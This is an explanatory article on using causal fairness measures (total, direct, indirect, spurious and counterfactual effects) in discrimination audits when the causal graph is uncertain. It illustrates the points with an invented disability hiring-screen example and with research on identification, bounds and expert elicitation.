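# Using causal fairness measures in discrimination audits when the causal graph is uncertain

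## What a causal discrimination audit measures and why it needs a graph

In a discrimination audit, an auditor examines decisions, such as who gets a job interview, a loan or a university place, to find out whether people fare worse because of a protected attribute (a characteristic such as race, sex or disability on which the law or the audit forbids discrimination). The traditional method is to compare rates, such as the shares of women and men admitted. Causal fairness measures, which researchers have developed mostly since 2017, estimate how much of such a difference the protected attribute itself produces, and by what route. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) reviews nineteen of them. Applying one requires a dataset and a set of assumptions about what causes what, usually drawn as a diagram, and auditors rarely know whether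 the diagram is right.

### One screening system, two explanations

An invented example shows how much an audit depends on the causal graph. An employer's screening system handles 2,000 applications, half from disabled people and half from non-disabled people. It invites 52% of the non-disabled applicants to interview and 26% of the disabled ones. This gap of 26 percentage points is the demographic parity gap, the difference in favourable decision rates between groups with no causal adjustment. The auditor has data on one other variable, whether each applicant's work history is unbroken.

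| Group | Work history | Applicants | Invited | Invitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disabled | Unbroken | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| Non-disabled | With gaps | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Disabled | Unbroken | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Disabled | With gaps | 600 | 60 | 10% |

An employment gap sets an applicant back 40 points in either group. Disabled applicants also do 10 points worse than other applicants with the same kind of history. The table doesn't show why 60% of disabled applicants have gaps when only 20% of the others do. Disability may have caused the gaps, because people stopped work for treatment or employers turned them away. Or long unemployment may have come first and damaged people's health until they became disabled.

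Both stories have some evidence. *A meta-analysis of unemployment risk factors for middle-aged workers* (Shiri, Poutanen and colleagues, 2025) pooled longitudinal studies of workers aged 40 to 64 and found that mental health conditions raised the risk of later unemployment by 48%, and less than good self-rated health by 44%. Diabetes, heart disease, musculoskeletal disorders and limitations in daily activities showed no clear effect, so the link from disability to gaps seems to depend on the disability. For the opposite direction, *The Level and Development of Unemployment before Disability Retirement* (Laaksonen and Blomgren, 2020) cites a Norwegian study in which losing a job more than doubled the risk of permanent disability retirement, though some of that may reflect who applies for a pension rather than who falls ill. In its own Finnish register data, future disability retirees had about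 39 more days of unemployment a year than matched controls. Laaksonen and Blomgren think it likely that poor health and unemployment each contribute to the other.

### Drawing the explanations as graphs

A causal graph is a diagram of variables and arrows without loops, in which an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. In the invented case both explanations share two arrows, one from disability to the invitation and one from work history to the invitation. They differ in the arrow between disability and work history. Call the version in which disability produces gaps the disability-first graph, and the version in which unemployment produces disability the unemployment-first graph. (A feedback process fits neither as it stands. To draw one without a loop, the auditor has to split the variables by date, so that health at 30 affects work at 32, which affects health at 35.)

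The role of work history depends on the direction of that arrow. In the disability-first graph, work history is a mediator, a variable through which the protected attribute affects the decision. In the unemployment-first graph, it is a confounder, which here means a variable that affects both the protected attribute and the decision.

The invitation is a collider in both graphs, which means that arrows from two other variables point to it. Selecting cases by the value of a collider distorts the relation between those variables. Among all applicants, the share with an unbroken work history differs by 40 points between the disabled and the non-disabled. Among invited applicants, it is 92% for the non-disabled and 77% for the disabled, a difference of 15 points. An auditor who saw only the invited applicants' files would badly underestimate how strongly disability and work history are related.

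A causal graph is a partial description of a structural causal model. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, define this model by four parts: the observed variables, the unobserved background factors, a function that produces each observed variable from its direct causes and background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. The graph shows only the possible direct causes of each variable. Plečko and Bareinboim add that an arrow allows for a direct influence, whereas a missing arrow rules one out, so the auditor's real assumptions are in the arrows left out.

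Two models of the invented case, one disability-first and one unemployment-first, generate exactly the table above. In both, the chance of an invitation is 10%, plus 10 percentage points if the person is non-disabled and 40 if their history is unbroken. The disability-first model determines who is disabled, then assigns an unbroken history to 40% of disabled people and 80% of non-disabled people. The unemployment-first model assigns an unbroken history to 60% of people, then assigns disability to a third of them and three quarters of everyone else.

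### The effects, in words and symbols

An intervention in a causal model replaces the function for one variable with a fixed value and leaves every other function unchanged, so that we can work out what follows. Looking only at disabled applicants also selects for the causes of their disability, whereas setting everyone's disability status by intervention removes the arrows from those causes to disability status.

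A is the protected attribute, with a₁ for non-disabled and a₀ for disabled. C is work history, and P(Y) is the probability of an invitation. Y(a) and C(a) are the decision and the work history that would result if an intervention set the attribute to a. The demographic parity gap, P(Y | a₁) − P(Y | a₀), compares the two groups as they are, while the causal quantities compare hypothetical states of the world.

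- The total effect is the change in the invitation rate if the attribute changed and everything downstream responded: P(Y(a₁)) − P(Y(a₀)).
- The direct effect is the part that bypasses the mediators. Treat disabled applicants as non-disabled but leave their work history as it is: P(Y(a₁, C(a₀))) − P(Y(a₀)).
- The indirect effect is the part that passes through the mediators. Go on treating the applicants as disabled, but give them the work history they would have had without the disability: P(Y(a₀, C(a₁))) − P(Y(a₀)).
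- The spurious effect is the part of the gap that the attribute does not cause. In the form that *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) takes from earlier work by Zhang and Bareinboim, it compares the two groups after giving both the same status: P(Y(a₀) | a₁) − P(Y(a₀) | a₀).

In the disability-first graph, nothing affects disability, so making everyone non-disabled yields the non-disabled rate of 52%, and making everyone disabled yields the disabled rate of 26%. The total effect is therefore the whole 26-point gap. To find the direct effect, we apply the non-disabled invitation rates to the disabled group's histories (40% unbroken). This gives 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%, so the direct effect is 10 points above the 26% rate. To find the indirect effect, we apply the disabled invitation rates to the non-disabled group's histories (80% unbroken). This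 gives 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%, so the indirect effect is 16 points above the 26% rate.

Under the unemployment-first graph, disability does not affect work history. Of the 2,000 applicants, 1,200 (60%) have an unbroken history. If all were non-disabled, the system would invite 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44% of them. If all were disabled, it would invite 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%. The total effect is 10 points, all of it direct. The remaining 16 points are spurious. If the non-disabled applicants had been disabled, they would have kept their better work histories and 42% of them would have been invited, compared with 26% of the applicants who are disabled.

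| Measure (percentage points) | Disability-first graph | Unemployment-first graph |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 26 | 26 |
| Total effect | 26 | 10 |
| Direct effect | 10 | 10 |
| Indirect effect | 16 | 0 |
| Spurious effect | 0 | 16 |

The direct and indirect effects sum to the total here because an unbroken history is worth 40 points in both groups. When its value differs between groups, effects measured from the same baseline no longer sum to the total. The dependence on one arrow is not specific to this example, though. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2023) derives the formulas for this pair of graphs and shows that the total effect equals the plain gap when the third variable is a mediator, but that estimating it requires adjusting for that variable when it is a confounder.

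### Which routes count as discrimination

Before treating any of these numbers as a finding of discrimination, the auditor must decide whether work history is an admissible mediator, which the audit accepts as a legitimate ground for the decision, or a proxy mediator, which it does not. Under the disability-first graph, the employer has 10 points left to justify if it may legitimately prefer an unbroken work history, and 26 if gaps merely stand in for disability.

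When there are several mediators, the auditor may need a path-specific effect, which is the part of the effect carried by a chosen set of routes. Makhlouf and colleagues use a hiring graph in which sex affects the decision both directly and through education and hobbies. They treat education as a fair basis for the decision and hobbies as a proxy for sex. If the chosen set π contains the direct route and the hobby route, the path-specific effect is P(Y(a₁ along π, a₀ along all other routes)) − P(Y(a₀)).

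"Spurious" is also a technical term for effects that, as *Fair Enough?* (2023) explains, lie causally before the protected attribute. Plečko and Bareinboim still place them, along with indirect effects, under disparate impact, the US legal doctrine on neutral practices that hit one group harder. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) likewise holds that every component of the gap, including the spurious ones, should be zero unless business necessity covers it. So an employer who proved the unemployment-first graph would have shown that disability did not produce the 16 points, but might still have to justify them.

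*Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) lists employment history among the variables that one account treats as a legitimate mediator and another treats as an effect of accumulated disadvantage. It also warns against confusing this disagreement about values with uncertainty about the direction of an arrow in the graph. Better data might settle the arrow's direction, but not the disagreement about values.

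### Why not stop at the plain gap

The plain gap has the advantage, as Zanna and colleagues acknowledge, that it can be measured without a full account of how the disparity arose. The 26-point gap doesn't depend on any assumption about disability and unemployment, but very different processes can produce the same figure.

Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with the University of California, Berkeley, where a well-known analysis found that men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. In the first of their two simplified models, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, and applying there adds 70 points to the chance of admission. Sex plays no part in the decision itself, and the gap is 0.2 × 70 = 14 points. In the second, the university ignores the department and adds 14 points for men. Both models produce the same gap, but only the second involves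 direct discrimination. Breaking admissions down by department would distinguish these two models. The invented disability case is harder because every cell of the table is the same under both graphs, so even unlimited data on applications could not distinguish them.

A gap of zero can also mislead. Makhlouf and colleagues imagine a system that decides which teachers to fire, and ask whether it penalises teachers whose classes started the year at a low level. It fires 5.8% of teachers with weak classes and 5.8% of those with strong ones. But school location affects both the level of the class and the decision, and in rich neighbourhoods the few teachers with weak classes face a 25% chance of dismissal. Adjusted for location, the dismissal rate would be 13% if every teacher were given a weak class and about 4.4% if every teacher were given a strong one.

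Causation also matters legally. Disparate treatment is the US doctrine on treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Binkytė and colleagues note that plaintiffs suing under it have to show a causal connection between the attribute and the decision. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), moving from testing for unfairness to testing for discrimination often relies on causal knowledge.

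The invented case resembles a current legal dispute. In June 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco allowed a claim to proceed that Workday's hiring software can weed out applicants through "proxy indicators" of disability such as employment gaps, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The judge did not find that the software does this, and Workday calls the claims false. In *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022), the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, described a chatbot that rejects everyone with significant employment gaps. It reasoned that the chatbot may screen out an applicant because of a disability if the disability caused that applicant's gap, which is the causal link the disputed arrow represents.

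The EEOC also cautioned that comparing group averages does not rule out disability bias, since each disability is unique. This caution applies as much to the causal averages above as to the plain gap, because an auditor cannot tell from a total effect of 10 points which applicants lost an interview.

### Recorded decisions and system output

So far Y has stood for "the decision", but an auditor may study either recorded decisions, such as the invitations that human recruiters sent out over the past five years, or the output of an automated system, which papers often write as Ŷ. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) separates the fairness of the process that generated the data from the fairness of the predicted outcome. Audits of the two can reach different answers, for instance when a developer trains a system on biased records but withholds the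 disability column.

When people make the decisions, every arrow in the graph is a conjecture, including those that lead into the decision. An automated system removes some of this guesswork. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a prediction comes from a known function, while the functions that produce applicants' features remain unknown. An auditor with full access can list the system's inputs. If disability is not among them, it has no direct arrow to the output, and the 10 "direct" points in the invented case must come through some input that the auditor left out of the graph. The audit could still label them "direct" because an effect is direct only relative to the variables in the graph.

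Workday says its technology uses only job qualifications, not protected traits. If true, this would rebut a charge of direct use, but not the charge about employment gaps, which concerns an indirect route. Even with full access to the software, an auditor could not tell whether disability led to the gaps or the gaps led to disability, because that happened before the applicants applied.

### Where a graph could come from

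Causal measures therefore let an auditor divide the gap by cause and route, but they require a causal graph, which the auditor seldom has. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) points out that counterfactual fairness results depend on a single, fully specified graph, and that practitioners are rarely sure of theirs. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's prediction would have been the same had their protected attribute been different. The claims an auditor can properly make when the graph is in doubt depend partly on identification, the conditions under which ordinary records suffice to compute a given measure, and partly on how the auditor obtained the graph.

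One way to get a graph is to ask people who know the field, who in the invented case might be occupational physicians, labour economists and disabled workers themselves. The other is causal discovery, in which an algorithm infers a graph, or part of one, from data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* says that discovery needs to be complemented by expert knowledge, and acknowledges that the experts may not agree. With only the three columns of the invented case, an algorithm that relies on patterns of association can't tell the two graphs apart, because both imply the same table. Knowing when each disability began would help far more than having another million applications.

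## What must be known before each measure can be computed

Even with a correct causal graph, an auditor may not be able to compute the measure the audit calls for from recorded decisions alone. A measure is identifiable if every structural causal model that satisfies the stated assumptions and reproduces the data gives the same value for it. Makhlouf and colleagues explain that a measure is not identifiable if two models share a graph and a dataset but give different values for it.

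Makhlouf and colleagues rank fairness measures on Judea Pearl's "causation ladder". Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are observation, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened to the same people in other circumstances). The demographic parity gap requires only observation. The causal measures require more, and how much more varies considerably among them.

In the formulas below, Z stands for the confounders and W for the mediators. In the invented screening case, work history is a mediator (W) under the disability-first graph and a confounder (Z) under the unemployment-first graph.

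### Total effect

The total effect is the difference between two rates, P(Y(a₁)) and P(Y(a₀)). The adjustment formula gives each of them:

P(Y(a)) = Σ_z P(Y | a, z) P(z)

We find the rate for people with status a at each value of the confounders, then average those rates using the confounders' distribution in the whole population. We calculated the rates of 44% and 34% for the unemployment-first graph this way.

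The formula is valid if Z accounts for every common cause of the attribute and the decision and contains nothing that the attribute affects. It also requires positivity, because an auditor can't compute a rate for a combination of attribute and Z values that never occurs.

Researchers dispute how often hidden common causes are a problem. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, expect demographic attributes to be free of them. Plečko and Bareinboim disagree. In data on COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, they find that race is associated with both age and sex. Age doesn't cause race, so the link presumably reflects some history that the dataset leaves out. The assumption looks even weaker for disability, since there is evidence that unemployment can precede disability.

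A hidden common cause of the attribute and the decision can make it impossible to tell from the data whether the total effect is positive or negative. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the simplest case, the "bow graph", in which the attribute affects the decision and an unrecorded factor affects both. In the invented case, the system invites 52% of non-disabled applicants, but the data don't show how many of the disabled half of the pool it would have invited had they not been disabled. It could be anywhere from none to all. The same is true of the non-disabled half, had they been disabled. The total effect can therefore lie anywhere from −37 to +63 points. With a yes-or-no attribute and decision, this interval is always 100 points wide, so it always includes zero.

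### Interventional fairness

Interventional fairness, which Salimi and co-authors proposed in 2019, fixes other variables as well as the attribute. For any set K of other variables, and any values k, it requires

P(Y(a₁, k)) = P(Y(a₀, k))

When K is empty, this condition requires the total effect to be zero. A weaker version, justifiable fairness, applies only to sets K that include all the admissible variables. If K consists of the mediators, the formula is P(Y(a, w)) = Σ_z P(Y | a, w, z) P(z). The auditor must then rule out hidden common causes of the mediators and the decision, as well as of the attribute and the decision.

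In the invented example, the two groups' invitation rates are 60% and 50% if everyone is given an unbroken history, and 20% and 10% if everyone is given a gap. The difference is 10 percentage points in both cases, under either graph. An experimenter could in principle check this difference by submitting applications with assigned statuses and histories, which makes interventional fairness easier to defend than the measures higher on the ladder.

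Interventions on the attribute itself are harder to make sense of. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, note that nobody can randomise a person's race or gender, and that even imagining the intervention is difficult. They suggest intervening on a proxy instead, such as a name. They define a system as free of proxy discrimination if the distribution of its output stays the same whatever value an intervention gives the proxy. This makes the audit more manageable, but the audit then answers a narrower question.

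### Direct and indirect effects

The usual route from data to the direct and indirect effects is the mediation formula:

Direct effect = Σ_z Σ_w [P(Y | a₁, z, w) − P(Y | a₀, z, w)] P(w | a₀, z) P(z)

Indirect effect = Σ_z Σ_w P(Y | a₀, z, w) [P(w | a₁, z) − P(w | a₀, z)] P(z)

The direct effect is a weighted average of the differences in outcome between people who have the same recorded characteristics but a different status. The weights come from the distribution of mediators in the reference group, here disabled applicants, and the distribution of confounders in the whole population.

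The choice of weights makes no difference in the original example, because disabled applicants lose 10 points whatever their history. If they instead lost nothing with an unbroken history and 20 points with gaps, the direct effect under the disability-first graph would be 12 points, because 60% of disabled applicants have gaps. Weighting by the whole pool, where only 40% have gaps, would wrongly give 8 points. That figure would be correct under the unemployment-first graph, where work history is a confounder.

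These formulas require that no hidden cause links the attribute to the decision, the attribute to the mediators, or the mediators to the decision. An auditor can easily overlook the last condition, because randomising the attribute would satisfy only the first two.

Two hypothetical employers show what can go wrong. Both let applicants choose between a written and an oral test. Among both disabled and non-disabled applicants, 80% are skilled, but nobody records skill. Skilled non-disabled applicants choose the written test and unskilled ones the oral test, while disabled applicants do the opposite. The first employer can recognise skill and hires every skilled applicant. The second ignores skill and hires non-disabled applicants who took the written test and disabled applicants who took the oral test.

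The two employers hire the same people, and the total effect of disability is zero at both. At the first employer, the direct effect is also zero, since neither disability nor the choice of test affects the hiring decision. At the second, treating disabled applicants as non-disabled while leaving their choice of test unchanged would cut their hiring rate from 80% to 20%, a direct effect of −60 points. The mediation formula gives −60 for both, which is wrong for the first employer because skill is a hidden cause of both the choice of test and the hiring decision. An auditor who could assign the tests would soon be able to tell the employers apart, but an auditor with only the hiring records could not.

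Estimating P(Y(a₁, W(a₀))) also requires an assumption that no experiment can check. The quantity combines two hypothetical worlds, one in which the employer responds to a non-disabled applicant and one in which that same applicant has the work history they would have if disabled. To estimate it, the formula uses the invitation rate of non-disabled people who actually have such a history. This is valid only if the history someone would have when disabled carries no further information about how the employer would respond to them when non-disabled. Statisticians call this assumption cross-world independence. It follows from any structural causal model whose background factors are independent of one another, so an auditor who draws a graph without hidden causes usually assumes it without noticing. An auditor who doesn't want to assume it can still report the interventional comparison at each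 fixed value of the mediators.

### Path-specific effects

According to Wu and colleagues, Silvia Chiappa's definition of path-specific counterfactual fairness applies path-specific effects to individuals. Under this definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had their protected attribute been different along the unfair paths only.

Kilbertus and co-authors label variables because they consider judging every route from the attribute to the decision tedious in practice. They offer two definitions with opposite defaults. Under the sceptical definition, every route is suspect unless it contains an admissible mediator, and a route without one is "unresolved discrimination". Under the benevolent definition, every route is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. The definitions give different results for any mediator that the audit has not labelled, and for routes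 that contain both an admissible mediator and a proxy. Kilbertus and co-authors also prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the data can, in general, establish whether unresolved discrimination is present.

Some path-specific effects cannot be computed from the data even with the right graph and no hidden causes. Suppose that a gap in someone's work history affects the decision in two ways, because the recruiter sees it and because it lowers the applicant's credit score. The auditor considers the first route acceptable but not the second. To compute the effect of the second route alone, we have to give each disabled applicant two work histories at once, their own for the recruiter to see and the one they would have had if not disabled for the credit score. The result depends on how often the same person would have one history if disabled and another if not, which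 the data can't show because nobody is observed in both conditions. Wu and colleagues call this pattern the "kite graph". The problem disappears if the auditor accepts or rejects all effects through work history together.

### Counterfactual fairness for individuals

All the measures so far can be averages, and averages can conceal a lot. Kusner and co-authors point out that an average effect of zero is compatible with strong discrimination against half the population and strong favouritism towards the other half. Their definition therefore concerns the individual. With X for everything else on record about a person and Ŷ for the system's output, it requires

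P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every alternative status a′. The left side is what we observe for people with this profile, and the right side is what would have happened to those same people with a different status. Given a complete structural causal model, the calculation has three steps. Infer the person's background factors from their record, change the attribute, and recompute everything downstream.

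A correct graph is not enough to determine whether an individual's decision depends on the attribute. Suppose an unrecorded factor U is set by a fair coin toss for each applicant. In one model, the decision is simply U. In the other, the decision is U for applicants whose attribute is 0 and the opposite of U for those whose attribute is 1. Both models accept half of each group, and would still do so if an experimenter assigned the attribute at random. Yet changing an applicant's attribute would never change the decision in the first model and would always change it in the second.

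Whether this pair of models refutes the definition above depends on how the definition is read. Plečko and Bareinboim object that the original wording leaves open whether the requirement covers each person or only the average over people with the same profile. On the averaged reading, both coin models pass because every probability in them is one half. The two readings agree if the coin determines something on record, such as a test result, and the decision follows the test. An applicant with attribute 0 who failed would still have failed in the first model had their attribute been 1, but would certainly have passed in the second. The data and experimental results are the same as before, but the second model now violates the definition on both readings.

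Wu and colleagues describe the general structure behind such examples. With a yes-or-no attribute and decision, there are four types of people: those the system always accepts, those it never accepts, those it accepts only with the attribute, and those it accepts only without it. Data and experiments show the acceptance rate under each status, but not the share of people in each type. In the invented case, the rates under the disability-first graph are 52% without a disability and 26% with one. Given only those rates, it could be that 26% of applicants would lose an invitation because of disability and nobody would gain one, or that 52% would lose one and 26% would gain one.

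*Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2019) shows that, on the averaged reading and assuming no hidden causes, the counterfactual is unidentifiable exactly when the person's profile includes a mediator. Under the unemployment-first graph there is no mediator, and each disabled applicant's chance of an invitation would have been 10 points higher had they not been disabled. Under the disability-first graph, work history is a mediator, so the counterfactual is unidentifiable if the profile includes it.

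Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. To show that a system meets this condition, an auditor needs to know only which inputs the attribute affects. Few real systems meet it, because race, sex and disability affect so much of what appears on an application form.

Otherwise, Kusner and co-authors fill the gap with assumed equations. In their study of 21,790 American law students, one model makes each grade the sum of a constant, a term for race, a term for sex and a remainder specific to the student. Changing a student's race while keeping the remainder fixed then gives a definite counterfactual grade. They acknowledge that such equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, and should be treated as provisional conjectures.

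Wu, Zhang and Wu tested the effect of a wrong conjecture by generating data from a non-additive model and training classifiers on remainders computed as if the model were additive. For one of their four profiles, a logistic regression trained this way went from certain rejection to certain acceptance when the attribute changed.

### Bounds where no single answer exists

An auditor who can't identify a measure may still be able to limit it. The bound that Wu, Zhang and Wu derive for individual counterfactuals takes a simple form when the profile covers every variable. We don't know what mediators w the person would have had with the other status, so we try the least and the most favourable:

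min_w P(Y | a₁, z, w) ≤ P(Y(a₁) | a₀, z, w′) ≤ max_w P(Y | a₁, z, w)

Here w′ is the mediator value the person actually has. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit* (2021) restates the bound for profiles that omit some variables. Under the disability-first graph, a disabled applicant might have had either kind of work history if not disabled, so the system would have invited them with a probability between 20% and 60%.

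Wu and colleagues get narrower limits with linear programming. They treat the shares of the response types as unknowns, require them to reproduce the data, and search for the smallest and largest possible effect. Because this covers every model compatible with the graph and the data, no method can give narrower limits without further assumptions. In the invented case, the extra information is that 80% of all applicants would have an unbroken history if non-disabled and 40% if disabled. At least two thirds of the disabled applicants with gaps would therefore have had no gaps if they were not disabled.

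| Disabled applicant's history | Actual invitation rate | Rate if non-disabled, simple bound | Rate if non-disabled, tightest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 50% | 20% to 60% | 40% to 60% |
| With gaps | 10% | 20% to 60% | 47% to 60% |

Both papers turn such intervals into verdicts. The system is fair to people with a given profile if the whole interval for the effect lies within a tolerance, say 5 points either side of zero, and unfair to them if the whole interval lies above or below that range. Otherwise, the verdict is undetermined. Applicants with gaps in their history lose at least 37 points on the tighter bound, so the system is unfair to them. For those with an unbroken history, the effect could be anything from −10 to +10 points, so the verdict is undetermined.

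The published tests follow the same pattern. On synthetic data, Wu, Zhang and Wu could show unfairness for three of four profiles. The fourth profile's true effect of −4 points was within their tolerance, but its interval ran from −8 to +15, so the result was undetermined. For a path-specific effect with a true value of 18 points, an older method gave limits of −26 and +27, while linear programming gave 17.7 and 18.4.

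Those results assume no hidden causes. When Wu and colleagues allowed one that affected every variable, all four of their intervals were exactly 100 points wide. Useful bounds then require limiting how strong the hidden cause can be. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) derives such bounds for direct, indirect and spurious effects by replacing the probabilities in the formulas with their highest and lowest permitted values.

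A narrow interval may result entirely from the assumed graph. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* applies a Bayesian bounding method to COMPAS. It puts the spurious effect of race on the chance of a high risk score at 23 to 28 points, and the direct and indirect effects at exactly zero. But its graph, which combines the output of a discovery algorithm with the researchers' judgement, has no causal path from race to the score. The zeros are therefore assumptions, and the spurious effect must equal the raw gap of 25 points. The graph constrains the effects of sex less, and the interval for the spurious effect of sex runs from −13 to +15 points. Plečko and Bareinboim's graph for the same COMPAS data has arrows from race to prior offences, to the charge and to the prediction itself, so an auditor who started from it could not have reported the zeros.

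### Sorting variables instead of drawing every arrow

A full causal graph of a dozen variables requires a decision about each of 66 pairs, and few auditors could defend every one. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that most audits don't need this much detail. Their standard fairness model sorts the variables into only four groups: the protected attribute, the confounders, the mediators and the outcome. The auditor decides which variables the attribute may affect and assumes that no hidden causes distort the relations between the groups, but doesn't draw arrows within a group. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the total, direct, indirect and spurious effects are the same for every graph that groups the variables in the same way.

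The directions of the arrows within each group don't matter because the confounders enter the formulas above only through their joint distribution, P(z), and the mediators only through P(w | a, z). Both can be estimated from the data without knowing those directions. If education and income are both mediators, an auditor who is unsure which affects the other can guess wrong without changing the result. The auditor also doesn't need to know why the attribute and the confounders are associated. In an audit of COMPAS, for example, the auditor can adjust for age without explaining its association with race, as long as race does not affect age.

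Putting a variable in the wrong group can still change the result substantially. The two graphs of the invented case differ in this way, and their total effects are 26 and 10 points. Such mistakes are not unusual. Plečko and Bareinboim give the ZIP code as an example of a confounder, but in an example about predicting crime, Kusner and co-authors draw an arrow from race to neighbourhood because of segregated housing, which makes neighbourhood a mediator. Some variables belong partly in each group. An auditor who knows when each disability began could split work history in two, treating gaps before that date as confounders and later gaps as mediators.

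Hidden causes are as much of a problem as before. At the two employers with the written and oral tests, an auditor would correctly classify the choice of test as a mediator and still estimate a direct effect of −60 points for an employer whose true direct effect is zero. The simplification also doesn't make individual counterfactuals computable, because Plečko and Bareinboim say those need assumptions beyond even a full graph.

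It also doesn't separate admissible mediators from proxy mediators, a distinction many audits depend on, because both kinds are in the same group. Suppose another system uses credit records and ignores work history, and a good credit record raises the chance of an invitation by 50 percentage points. The auditors accept work history as a legitimate ground but regard credit as a proxy for disability.

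| Group | Unbroken history | Good credit, if unbroken | Good credit, if gaps | Good credit overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disabled | 80% | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| Disabled | 40% | 60% | 20% | 36% |

The indirect effect through both mediators together is 0.26 × 50 = 13 points, whichever comes first. The order does affect how much of that passes through work history, and the table fits both orders equally well. If gaps in work history come first and lead to unpaid bills, applying the non-disabled group's credit rates to the disabled group's work histories isolates the route from disability to credit that bypasses work history. This gives 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46% with good credit, compared with the actual 36%, so the route carries 0.10 × 50 = 5 points. The other 8 run through work history and then credit. If poor credit comes first and causes gaps because employers who check credit turn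 people away, all 13 points reach the decision without passing through work history.

Under the sceptical definition, unresolved discrimination is therefore 5 points in one case and 13 in the other, and an auditor who can't establish the order has to report the range. A graph that leaves only this arrow undirected would give the same range. Under the benevolent definition, all 13 points pass through a proxy either way, so the order doesn't matter for this system. It would matter if the system also used work history, because poor credit could then affect the decision by causing gaps.

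## Drawing the graph from expert knowledge

A labour economist or a disabled jobseeker may know, for example, whether debt leads to gaps in people's work histories or the gaps lead to debt. Elicitation means turning such knowledge into a causal graph. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, warn that experts can disagree or hold biased assumptions, so the auditor needs a procedure that records each judgement and the reasons for it.

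### From variables to arrows

The auditor starts by listing the variables, including suspected causes that nobody recorded, such as skill at the two employers with the written and oral tests. The list also has to be short enough to work through. *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness* (2023) describes graphs of 46 variables, or 1,035 pairs, as impractical for its six experts to draw from scratch. Instead, an algorithm drafted the graphs, and the experts were asked to mark arrows they disagreed with and add missing ones. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua also suggest starting from an algorithm's draft. The drawback is that an arrow stays in the graph even if nobody looks at it closely.

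The next constraint is time order. An effect can't precede its cause, so dates rule out many arrows without debate. *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both* (Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt, 2024) sorts the variables into three tiers, with protected attributes first, the decision last and everything else in between. No arrow may point to an earlier tier. In a graph of 12 variables with one protected attribute and one decision, this rule allows only one arrow direction for 21 of the 66 pairs and leaves the other 45 open.

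The rule that nothing else affects the protected attribute suits sex at birth better than disability. In the hypothetical screening case, it would rule out the unemployment-first graph without evidence. Auditors can avoid this by splitting work history at the date each disability began, which gives four tiers: earlier work history, disability, later work history, and decision.

For each remaining pair, the auditor asks the experts whether changing one variable would change the other if everything else on the list stayed fixed. For example, if disability lowers income only by interrupting work, the graph needs arrows from disability to work history and from work history to income, but none from disability to income. Experts can require an arrow, forbid it or leave the question open. Because leaving out an arrow makes a stronger claim than including it, the auditor should keep an arrow when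 the experts are unsure whether it exists. If they are unsure of its direction, the auditor needs two graphs, one for each direction.

Taking a vote on each arrow seems a natural way to settle disagreements, but it can produce a graph that no expert believes. Suppose three experts each draw two arrows:

- The first thinks job loss causes debt and debt causes illness.
- The second thinks debt causes illness and illness causes job loss.
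- The third thinks illness causes job loss and job loss causes debt.

The majority vote produces a loop even though none of the three experts drew one, because each of its three arrows wins by two votes to one. *iTAG* (2026), which uses majority votes to build consensus graphs of the causal claims in texts, describes the same problem. Its procedure removes the arrow with the least support from any loop and breaks ties by the order in which the variables are listed. That may be good enough for a dataset of annotated texts, but in an audit the order of the list could decide whether work history is treated as a mediator or a confounder.

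*Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) also turns each expert's arrows into yes-or-no judgements, but lets the result for one arrow depend on a ranking of arrows that starts from the prediction. This method provides no better evidence about the world. Asking why the experts disagree is more useful. The three experts above may be thinking of different periods in people's lives. If so, splitting the variables by date could satisfy all of them.

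### Separating facts from labels

The last step is to label each mediator as admissible or as a proxy. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua would give this task to the domain experts too, but the experts' knowledge covers only part of it. A labour economist may know whether people with employment gaps do worse at work, but it is a question of law and values whether an employer may turn disabled people away because of such gaps.

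In the invented case, someone who wants to cut the effect that the employer must justify from 26 points to 10 can either reverse an arrow or change a label. If the auditor collects judgements about arrows and labels separately, preferably from different people, anyone reading the audit can see which was changed.

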